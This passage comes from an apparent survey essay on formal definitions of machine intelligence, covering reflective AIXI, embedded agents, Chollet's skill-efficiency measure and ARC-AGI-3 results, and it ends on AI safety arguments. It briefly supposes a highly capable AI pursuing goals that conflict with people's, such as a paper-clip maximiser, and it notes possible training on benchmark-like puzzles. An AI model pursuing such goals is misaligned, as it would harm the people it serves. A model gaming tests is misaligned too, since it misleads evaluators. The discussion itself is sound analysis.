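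*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round a player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so these beliefs are consistent. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

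Leike and colleagues found a far larger consistent set by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The machines can toss coins and can also consult the oracle, so its answers have to be right even about machines that act on them.

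This seems to lead to a contradiction. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, T always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, T always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong.

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, T outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed. No other mixture works. For example, if the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, T would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the correct answer would be a definite no. When a machine may run forever without an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, with some freedom in how it does so. Every environment in the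 new class therefore keeps responding.

Reflective AIXI maximises expected reward over all environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. Leike and colleagues prove that a machine with the same oracle can also compute the mixture of these environments and a best policy for it. One of the agent's hypotheses can therefore contain an exact copy of the agent, or a copy with a fault in its memory, whereas ordinary AIXI has no such hypotheses.

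### Why the reflective version is easier to approximate

Exact AIXI is hard to compute partly because it has to recognise ties between actions. Reflective AIXI avoids this by using the oracle to compare actions. If action α is worth 0.7 and action β is worth 0.5, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the agent chooses α. If the two actions are worth the same, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle can give either answer, which is harmless because both actions are best.

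Leike and colleagues also prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approach its answers, though there is no general way to compute how close it is. At stage *k* the program proposes answers to the first *k* questions, as probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the machines for *k* steps and checks for contradictions. If it can't extend its answers consistently to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has finitely many possible sets of answers, so the program eventually stops revising its answers at any given stage.

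Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because one can stop its approximation at any time and get a provisional action. Nobody has shown that this is possible for exact AIXI.

However, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues construct starting weights that make the first player repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all by showing tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because its weights lead it to expect zero reward forever if it changes its play. The players don't know that they are playing matching pennies, so they can't rule this out.

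The problem disappears if the players use Thompson sampling. Each player picks an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. This makes the players explore enough that, with probability approaching 1, each ends up playing almost as well as possible against the others. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They also give a proof for players who know which game they are repeating, a case they think the 2016 paper did not state or prove quite correctly.

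All of this depends on every player using the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for separate agents in the real world, though they consider it sensible for an agent modelling itself. Reflective AIXI also has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know how it would treat a chance to improve its own program. Its hypotheses can describe a damaged copy of the agent, but the real agent is still outside the environment, where nothing can damage it.

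### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own choices

AIXI's equation takes for granted that AIXI will make the best possible choices later. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023, has to predict its later choices instead. Alongside the mixture of environments ξ, it has a mixture ζ of policies that it might turn out to be following, and its own past actions are the evidence for them. After history *h*, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

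V(ζ, ξ | h a),

which is the reward it expects if it takes *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts.

Suppose one action pays 0.5 immediately, while another leads to a puzzle that pays 1 for the right answer. If AIXI's hypotheses determine the answer, it values the puzzle at 1. If Self-AIXI predicts from its record that it will answer correctly only 30% of the time, it values the puzzle at 0.3 and takes the 0.5. Self-AIXI also compares only its next actions instead of searching every possible plan. Wyeth and colleagues think human planning may work similarly, since people make plans without knowing what strategy they will eventually follow.

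Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches that of the best policy if its own policy is one of those in ζ, but they gave no set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle are such a set. Catt and colleagues' argument also needs a technical condition about how Self-AIXI would act after histories it doesn't normally produce. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition.

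Self-AIXI assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so it treats its actions as evidence about what kind of agent it is but not about the rest of the world. This assumption is unrealistic if the world contains other agents built in the same way.

### Predicting oneself and others together

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. Its agent's hypotheses are "universes", each a single rule for everything that happens, including the agent's own actions. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also take this form, but they don't include the process that generates its true history. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents whose hypotheses include the true universe as well as every computable one. These agents can predict one another consistently, even though each is predicting the others'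 predictions.

An agent like this can learn about others from its own choices. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an AI agent plays against an identical copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes that its twin will make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from defecting, so it cooperates if *q* is more than 3/4. A conventional player treats the twin's choice as independent of its own, so it defects, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the twin does.

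Meulemans and colleagues prove that their weights always make an agent's policy informative about its environment to some degree, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description and so gets more weight. If describing one agent takes 500 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 1,000. A second copy of the first agent might need only ten more bits, so the universe with the copy would start with about 2^490 times the weight of the universe with two unrelated agents.

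They also introduce two kinds of equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, every agent responds as well as it can, given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about similarity. They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. This guarantee is limited because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong.

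Meulemans and colleagues also take a side in an old dispute in decision theory. Supporters of causal decision theory hold that an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and cooperating does not cause the twin to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that ignoring a real similarity throws away information. Their mathematics shows what an agent will do if it treats that similarity as evidence, but not whether it is rational to do so. They also rely on reflective oracles, so Wyeth and colleagues' doubt about separate agents sharing an oracle applies here too.

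### A string of bits in a world that computes it

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, change the measure. They begin with Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, the search for the best program a particular machine can run in the time available. They then move the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can read and change them. Finally, they let the environment do the agent's computing.

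The agent is now a string of bits, π₁, which its programmers place in the world. The world's own rules determine what happens to it afterwards. Its value satisfies

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [ γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ]

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ, the contents of the agent's part of the world at step *t*. The distribution ρ gives the probability of those contents, *u* is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The best agent is the string with the highest V(π₁) among those of at most *l* bits. Without this limit, the best string might be infinitely long.

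| | Υ | Orseau and Ring's value |
|---|---|---|
| What has a score | A rule π for choosing actions | A string of at most *l* bits, π₁ |
| The world | Every computable environment, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)) | One distribution ρ, which may itself be a weighted mixture |
| The agent's choices | Probabilities given by π | No separate term, since ρ covers them |
| The goal | Reward sent by the environment | Utility *u* of the history of the bits |
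| What keeps the total finite | Only environments with a total reward of at most 1 count | The weights γₜ add up to 1 |
| Computing power | Unlimited | Whatever the world provides |

This fixes the failure in Botworld, because two programs that choose the same actions but fill their registers differently are now different strings and can have different values. An agent also scores higher if it raises its utility by keeping its processor cool or moving to a faster computer.

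Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a small square of cells, part of which is its "heart", and *u* is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it.

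Suppose the next step has a weight of 1/2, the one after it 1/4, and so on. Suppose a fragile square's heart lasts forever in half of the possible surroundings and only one step in the other half. The square's value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. A square whose defences always preserve its heart for exactly three steps has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, so it is the better agent by this measure.

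The same example shows how little the measure assumes about intelligence. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells never changes if nothing touches it, so if the heart is such a block and no gliders come, it gets the maximum value without doing anything. A high value therefore indicates intelligence only if achieving the goal in that world requires intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

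Υ includes a different goal in each environment, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula has a single utility function. That function could be based on a reward that the world writes into the bits, but an agent might then be able to write the reward itself. There also isn't always a clear agent to reward, because after the first step the string may spread, move or merge with its surroundings, and πₜ can even cover the whole world. The part of the world that *u* evaluates then determines what counts as the agent's success.

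Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they know too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. If ρ is a universal mixture, its weights depend on a reference machine, as they do in Υ. If ρ is a realistic model of physics, someone has to supply the model.

### Intelligence as generalisation

Bennett proposes a more fundamental change. He thinks software can't be judged apart from the hardware that runs it, so he starts with the states of the environment and treats body, mind and surroundings as parts of it.

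In Bennett's framework, a fact is the set of states in which it is true. A system's body determines a finite vocabulary of facts, and only these can figure in its behaviour. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete descriptions, and the correct ways to complete them. A policy is a set of facts that restricts how the system completes an input. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise, which means learning from a few examples a policy that also works for a larger task.

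He argues that the best policy to choose is the weakest one that fits the examples. "Weakest" means compatible with the most possible descriptions, so it is about what a policy allows and not how long it takes to write down. For example, a robot might see a lamp that is red or green and a sign that is round or square, and either press a button or wait. Its vocabulary has six facts. Suppose it has one example, in which pressing is correct when the lamp is red and the sign is round. Three of the policies that fit are:

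| Policy | Descriptions that include it |
|---|---|
| Press | 9 |
| Red, press | 3 |
| Red, round, press | 1 |

Bennett's rule selects "press". If the full task also requires pressing when the lamp is green and the sign is square, this is the only one of the three policies that generalises. If the robot should wait in that case, every policy in this vocabulary fails. A richer vocabulary might include a fact that links the lamp's colour to the action.

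Bennett's upper bound for a task therefore depends on both the vocabulary and the policy. He defines the utility of a vocabulary as the number of descriptions compatible with the weakest correct policy, minus the number of correct outputs. A system reaches the bound if it has the vocabulary with the highest utility and chooses the weakest correct policy in it. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every possible fact. No physical system can have such a vocabulary, and even a large finite one could make tasks too hard to compute, so Bennett regards the bound as unattainable.

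He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than researchers have supposed. The bound alone doesn't support this, because it doesn't show how close a real machine could come to it. A machine might fall far short of perfect generalisation and still generalise much better than people do.

Bennett's claim of objectivity also depends on treating all tasks in a vocabulary as equally likely. He argues that any other distribution would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weighting is also a choice, and changing the vocabulary changes both the set of tasks and the counts. If the robot could also register hot and cold, every number in the table would triple, even if temperature were irrelevant to the task. Wyeth and Hutter's survey of embedded versions of AIXI does not discuss Bennett's proposal.

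### Agents smaller than the world that simulates them

Under the big world hypothesis, the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may be unable to learn a perfect fixed solution and should keep adapting instead. Earlier researchers imposed limits on memory or computing power by hand. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive a limit from the agent's place in the world, because an agent inside a world has to be smaller than that world.

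Lewandowski and colleagues model the world as a computation, such as the Game of Life, that can simulate any program and in which each part changes according to its immediate surroundings. An agent is a finite region of this world that receives inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs. They prove that if these inputs and outputs are the agent's only contact with the rest of the world, it is equivalent to an agent in an ordinary interaction loop. Its environment has infinitely many states, and the agent can observe only part of them. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore a pattern within the world, so Lewandowski and colleagues don't need to assume that the two are separate.

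They propose to measure the agent's "interactivity", the amount by which its past makes its future behaviour easier to describe:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that prints the future behaviour given the past behaviour as input. Behaviour includes the agent's inputs as well as its outputs. An agent that only repeats one action in unchanging surroundings has low interactivity, because its future is simple. Patternless behaviour also scores low, because the past doesn't help to predict it. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience.

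Lewandowski and colleagues use the world itself as the reference machine, which removes one arbitrary choice from the definition. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that greater capacity allows more. But complex, predictable behaviour need not be clever. An agent that stored 1,000 patternless binary digits and then repeated them would have an interactivity of roughly 1,000 bits. The measure also contains no reward, so it doesn't show whether an agent achieves anything. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a speculative thesis, and suggest that an agent with high interactivity could also learn to pursue goals of comparable complexity.

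Interactivity is uncomputable because it depends on K, so they replace program length with prediction error. They compare two versions of an agent's predictor, one frozen at the current moment and one that keeps learning. The score is the frozen version's total squared error minus the learning version's, so totals of 10 and 4 give a score of 6. If the agent stops learning, the two versions are the same and the score is zero.

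They tried this on small neural networks that observed only their own actions. Each network had to act in ways that a predictor could predict only if it kept learning. Deep linear networks kept their scores up by producing slowly changing waves of actions. Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, soon collapsed and produced actions without any predictable structure. Making the linear networks deeper raised their scores a lot, while making them wider helped only slightly.

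### From a definition to a number

Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues are designs for ideal agents, not scores. One could turn Reflective AIXI into a score by replacing the environment set E in Legg and Hutter's formula with the environments that a reflective oracle makes computable. An agent's score would then depend partly on how well it deals with other agents as powerful as AIXI. If rewards are discounted and the oracle is limit computable, a program could approximate the score of any computable agent, but could not compute how close the approximation was. The score would depend on the choice of oracle as well as on the reference machine.

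Orseau and Ring's value is easy to calculate in a toy world with known rules and surroundings if only a few steps matter. For a real robot, a tester would need to model everything that could affect its hardware and choose a utility function. Bennett's measure, weakness, can be counted directly when the vocabulary is small, as with the lamp and the button. An ordinary computer has far too many configurations to list, and the count would apply to only one task.

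Of the groups discussed here, only Lewandowski and colleagues report results from programs they ran. Their results show how much a network's predictions improve with continued learning. Each network is judged against its own predictor, so results for different designs are not on a common scale. None of these proposals has yet produced an intelligence score for an actual robot or chatbot.

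## Is the definition useful for judging what AI systems can do?

A high Υ would guarantee almost nothing about how an agent performs in our world. In Legg and Hutter's framework, our world counts as one of infinitely many environments, or as a separate environment for each task someone might set in it, and environments this complex have almost no weight. Even if the shortest program for such an environment were only 1,000 bits long, an agent that earned all the available reward in it would score at most about 10^(−301) more than one that earned none there but matched it everywhere else.

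A high score could still be indirect evidence of practical ability. Much of an agent's Υ comes from quickly finding regularities in simple environments, and our world is full of simple regularities, such as dropped objects falling. An agent that learns such patterns fast in simple environments may well learn them in our world too. Similarly, a person who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a general factor called *g*. But psychologists found that correlation by testing people. Researchers would have to test whether machines' scores in simple artificial environments predict success at practical tasks, and the early comparison in which Q-learning matched 20 people from a university is not encouraging.

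*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that we can rank all intelligent beings, even roughly, on one scale. It holds that we should expect the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious, and that such failures alone don't disprove outstanding general intelligence. It also holds that an excellent IQ score doesn't show that a system is good at anything else. Υ would still give these systems a number, because one can always add up weighted results. But the more uneven a system's abilities are, the less its total predicts how well it will do on any particular task.

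### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for training neural networks, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that it is a mistake to judge a mind apart from its body and surroundings. He used this argument against forecasts that an AI would rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

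Chollet imagined putting a newly created human brain in an octopus's body. He argued that because the brain has built-in expectations about hands that grab and eyes in a moving head, it might never learn to use eight arms and might not survive more than a few days. He added that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. He concluded that a mind, its senses and limbs, and its environment have to develop together, and compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. He also cited the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human.

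Yudkowsky replied that some ways of learning are plainly more general than others in a world with patterns. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal only for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession works for a coin with any bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 7 heads and 93 tails it gives about 8%. Laplace's rule uses only these totals, so it misses a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, which a person can notice. Solomonoff's method would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce. None of these methods would have an advantage if every sequence were equally likely, but in our world some sequences are more likely than others.

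Yudkowsky thought the octopus example raised an empirical question that didn't matter much. People at a console could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to drive cars, and needing three days to get used to a new body would hardly limit an AI. He argued that the children showed only a limit of human brains, which evolved where other people were always present and so were never selected to work without them. An engineer might still be able to build a brain that could. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game.

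Yudkowsky's reply is convincing about generality. Chollet's point that intelligence depends on an environment is not an objection to Υ, because Υ sums an agent's performance over environments. But Yudkowsky ranks methods by how they do in the kinds of environment our world is likely to produce, while Legg and Hutter give the most weight to environments with the shortest programs. These need not be the same environments, so his argument supports ranking agents by breadth but does not support Legg and Hutter's weights. Go is also an unusually favourable example, because a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs.

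### Skill that practice can buy

Chollet's second criticism centres on unlimited practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training data. For example, a program could store the right action for many closely spaced situations in a video game, then treat each new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data, it would master the game while hardly generalising. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably.

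We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing chess. The person must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't make the same inference about a program, because its programmers may have built in most of its skill.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task adds roughly this much to a system's score:

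skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He measures the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as shares of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share the system already contains. Experience is the share it gets from training. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing after combining the system's initial state with the simplest program that handles the training situations.

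Suppose the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 of them, gets 300 from training and works out the other 500, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Another starts with 600, gets 300 from training and works out the other 100, so its ratio is 0.1/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. Both end up equally skilled, but the first scores nine times as high. Υ doesn't penalize built-in knowledge in this way, and the second system might earn more reward because it starts closer to a solution.

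The tester chooses which tasks count and how much each one counts. Chollet recommends tasks that matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, and a fit person can also swim, climb mountains and play basketball, but no one is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

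The body matters less in this account than in the 2017 essay. Chollet thinks reflexes and other built-in knowledge about the senses and limbs are too specific to be interesting, unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. The inputs and outputs in his formula can belong to a robot, but they don't have to.

His formula is no easier to calculate than Υ, since it also depends on Kolmogorov complexity. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Which measure is more useful depends on what one wants to know. An employer who needs a job done today can ignore how a system learned to do it, but someone predicting how the system will handle a job that nobody prepared it for needs to know how it learned.

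Legg and Hutter had the second case in mind too, but every practical test is finite, so Chollet's warning applies to any estimate of Υ.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to control for preparation by testing AI systems on games they have never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest test, which has 135 games, 110 of them not public. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of five keys, undo the last move or select a cell, though not every game allows all of these. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to experiment to discover the rules and what counts as winning.

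The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They rely on ideas that psychologists think people have from very early in life, such as solid objects, gravity, inside and outside, and the difference between things and agents with goals. The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another, so they did not count two games as distinct if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical measure related to Kolmogorov complexity.

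Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, so a typical person might not solve them all.

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. An AI that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

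At the release in March 2026, every leading model scored far below that. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, when the foundation was still using the second-best of its ten human players as the standard. With the more typical human standard in the foundation's April paper, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly:

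| Model | Foundation's standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard set-up lets a model select notes to carry forward. In March, a model's whole reply carried over to its next turn, so the conditions were similar but perhaps not identical.

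Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard, so the score is not the share of levels it finished. The foundation observed that the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules, which suggests that failures on some levels account for much of the shortfall. With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

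### How close the games come to the definition

ARC-AGI-3 fits Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition well, because an agent has to achieve goals in a range of environments that it can't have fully prepared for. The games also have the same structure as the interaction loop. Nothing changes until the player acts, and only actions count against the score, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

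The scoring differs a great deal from Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives simple environments more weight. The games all have equal weight, and their later levels, which combine what the player has learned so far, count for more than the simple opening ones. The foundation also chose games that people can solve and uses people as the standard, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that didn't depend on any species. The human standard makes the scores easy to interpret, but the total can't go above 100%. Astra has nearly reached this limit, so the games can't measure how much better a future system is. Υ could score agents far above people, if anyone could calculate it.

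The two columns of scores also show that it isn't obvious what the agent is. In the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI then ran the model with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and the score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (The title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, while 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two figures may not cover the same games.)

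In Legg and Hutter's terms, a model that forgets its reasoning and the same model with its reasoning preserved follow different rules π, so they are different agents with different scores. Similarly, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats an ARC-AGI-3 game as a different environment if its description changes or its images are removed, even when the underlying game is the same.

Chollet considers a set-up fair if it contains no help designed for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for these games. The foundation's early trials show why he excludes such software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a set-up hand-built by researchers at Duke University, and 0% without it. On another game it scored 0% with or without the set-up. The researchers had supplied a strategy for one kind of game, and the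 model couldn't extend it to the other.

Preparation may also explain some of the rise in the standard scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and scored lower on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The foundation had already found signs of such preparation in its earlier tests, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for the puzzles' colours without being given the code.

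Memorising the public games wouldn't be enough for a high score, because the foundation deliberately made the private ones different. Astra's results are therefore good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this type. They are weaker evidence of how well it would do in other types of environment, which matter just as much for Legg and Hutter's "wide range".

### What systems without bodies have achieved

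Language models without bodies have also done work that is difficult for human experts. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Models are also helping to develop AI, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, by itself. All three claims come from OpenAI, and only the FrontierMath result comes from a test with a fixed set of problems.

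If intelligence means achieving difficult goals, these results are strong evidence against the claim that all intelligence requires a body. Someone who thinks intelligence also requires grounded meaning or a stake in the outcome can accept all of them and still deny that the models are intelligent.

The results are more limited evidence about whether intelligence can develop without a body. These models were trained without bodies, but on text written by people who had them. Their abilities may depend a good deal on human experience of the physical world, so the results don't show that intelligence would develop in a world where nobody had a body.

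ARC-AGI-3 also provides some evidence about physical intuition, which Ma and Narayanan thought might be impractical to acquire without a body. Its games use simple versions of gravity, momentum and bouncing, and Astra learned to predict them well enough to win. But the games take place on a coloured grid, which is much simpler than a room full of objects, and Astra had no time limit on each move.

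GPT-5.6 Sol could solve an open mathematical problem but did badly at games that many people find easy. Lack of a body can't have been the decisive obstacle, because Astra has since closed most of that gap without one. Sol's results therefore don't show that human-like intelligence depends on a human body. Astra's methods may still be unlike a person's, since it kept notes in a compact algebraic code of its own, recording coordinates, rules and planned moves.

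None of this is much evidence about physical skill. The foundation made its games turn-based so that they would test reasoning instead of reflexes. An essay in The Gradient argues that a general intelligence should also be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Chollet's own example of broad ability in 2019 was a robot that could enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. A model that does well on a grid might understand each step of making coffee and still lack the physical skill to make it.

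Laboratory science falls in between. The ARC-AGI-3 paper expects drug discovery and many other scientific fields to be highly automatable, and mentions an AI system that found a new result in quantum physics in late 2025. Theoretical work can be completed on a computer, but drug discovery also requires making and testing the drug. If a model advises a person at the bench, the outcome depends partly on that person's manual skill. A fair test would compare people doing the same physical procedure with and without the model, because a written exam can't show whether the advice helps in practice.

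### The sentence in use

Laboratories and benchmark designers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) using ideas close to Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence, but they don't use the formula. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This keeps the breadth of Legg and Hutter's definition, adds Chollet's concern with efficiency and replaces the infinite set of environments with human skills. OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which gives a lot of weight to tasks that would count for almost nothing in Υ.

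People can use these definitions to answer practical questions that they can't answer with the formula. Testers can choose a sample of human skills or paid jobs without measuring the complexity of the world, and they can repeat the test on each new model, which gives forecasters the figures they need. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto observed that if the trend continued, scores would be near the maximum by the end of 2026. Astra has since reached that level with its memory features. Nobody could have made a similar forecast for Υ, because there was no series of Υ scores for language models.

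The same system can also meet one definition but not another. Astra surpassed the human standard for efficiency in the games, but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much less open-ended than the real world. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the scores also don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's standard. OpenAI had not reported a result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on tasks from paid occupations.

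## Is the definition useful for reasoning about AI safety?

AI safety researchers use Legg and Hutter's work in two ways, neither of which requires calculating Υ. Those who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous usually use the one-sentence definition, because it describes what a system can achieve without assuming anything about what it will try to achieve. AIXI is used by researchers who want to prove something about a hypothetical agent.

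### High ability, any goal

A system that is very good at achieving goals could do great harm if its goals conflict with ours. This argument depends on a concept of intelligence that doesn't include wisdom or kindness. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition doesn't restrict the goals, so a system could count as intelligent for being excellent at curing diseases or at emptying bank accounts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

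Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote about the prospect of machines rapidly improving themselves, endorsed Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence but explicitly not their formula. Muehlhauser objected that the formula covers only agents that learn from reward. One reader replied that Muehlhauser could replace reward with utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome.

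Legg and Hutter's formula gives high scores only to agents that collect reward, so it can underrate agents that pursue other goals. Suppose a machine cares only about making paper clips and is superb at it. In an environment that rewards something else, it collects little reward, because it pursues reward only when that helps it make paper clips. Its Υ could be lower than a simple learning program's, yet it is still highly intelligent under their informal definition if judged by its own goals. The orthogonality thesis therefore fits the informal definition better than the formula.

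Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, rephrased Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. He considers "tasks" accurate because each of their environments already includes a goal. He added "cognitive" so that readers would not think stronger muscles make an agent more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's framework treats muscles as part of the environment.

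In a discussion of Ngo's version, a reader objected that Legg and Hutter make intelligence useful to an agent by definition. If extra computing power made an agent less successful across all environments, the agent would count as less intelligent. Yet an agent can sometimes gain by being provably less capable, for example because others then trust it more. Ngo agreed that a definition based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful. The objection weakens one step in the case for AI risk, the claim that a more intelligent system will get more of what it pursues. That claim is almost true by definition, so it gives no evidence that larger AI models will be more intelligent in this sense, or of what they will pursue.

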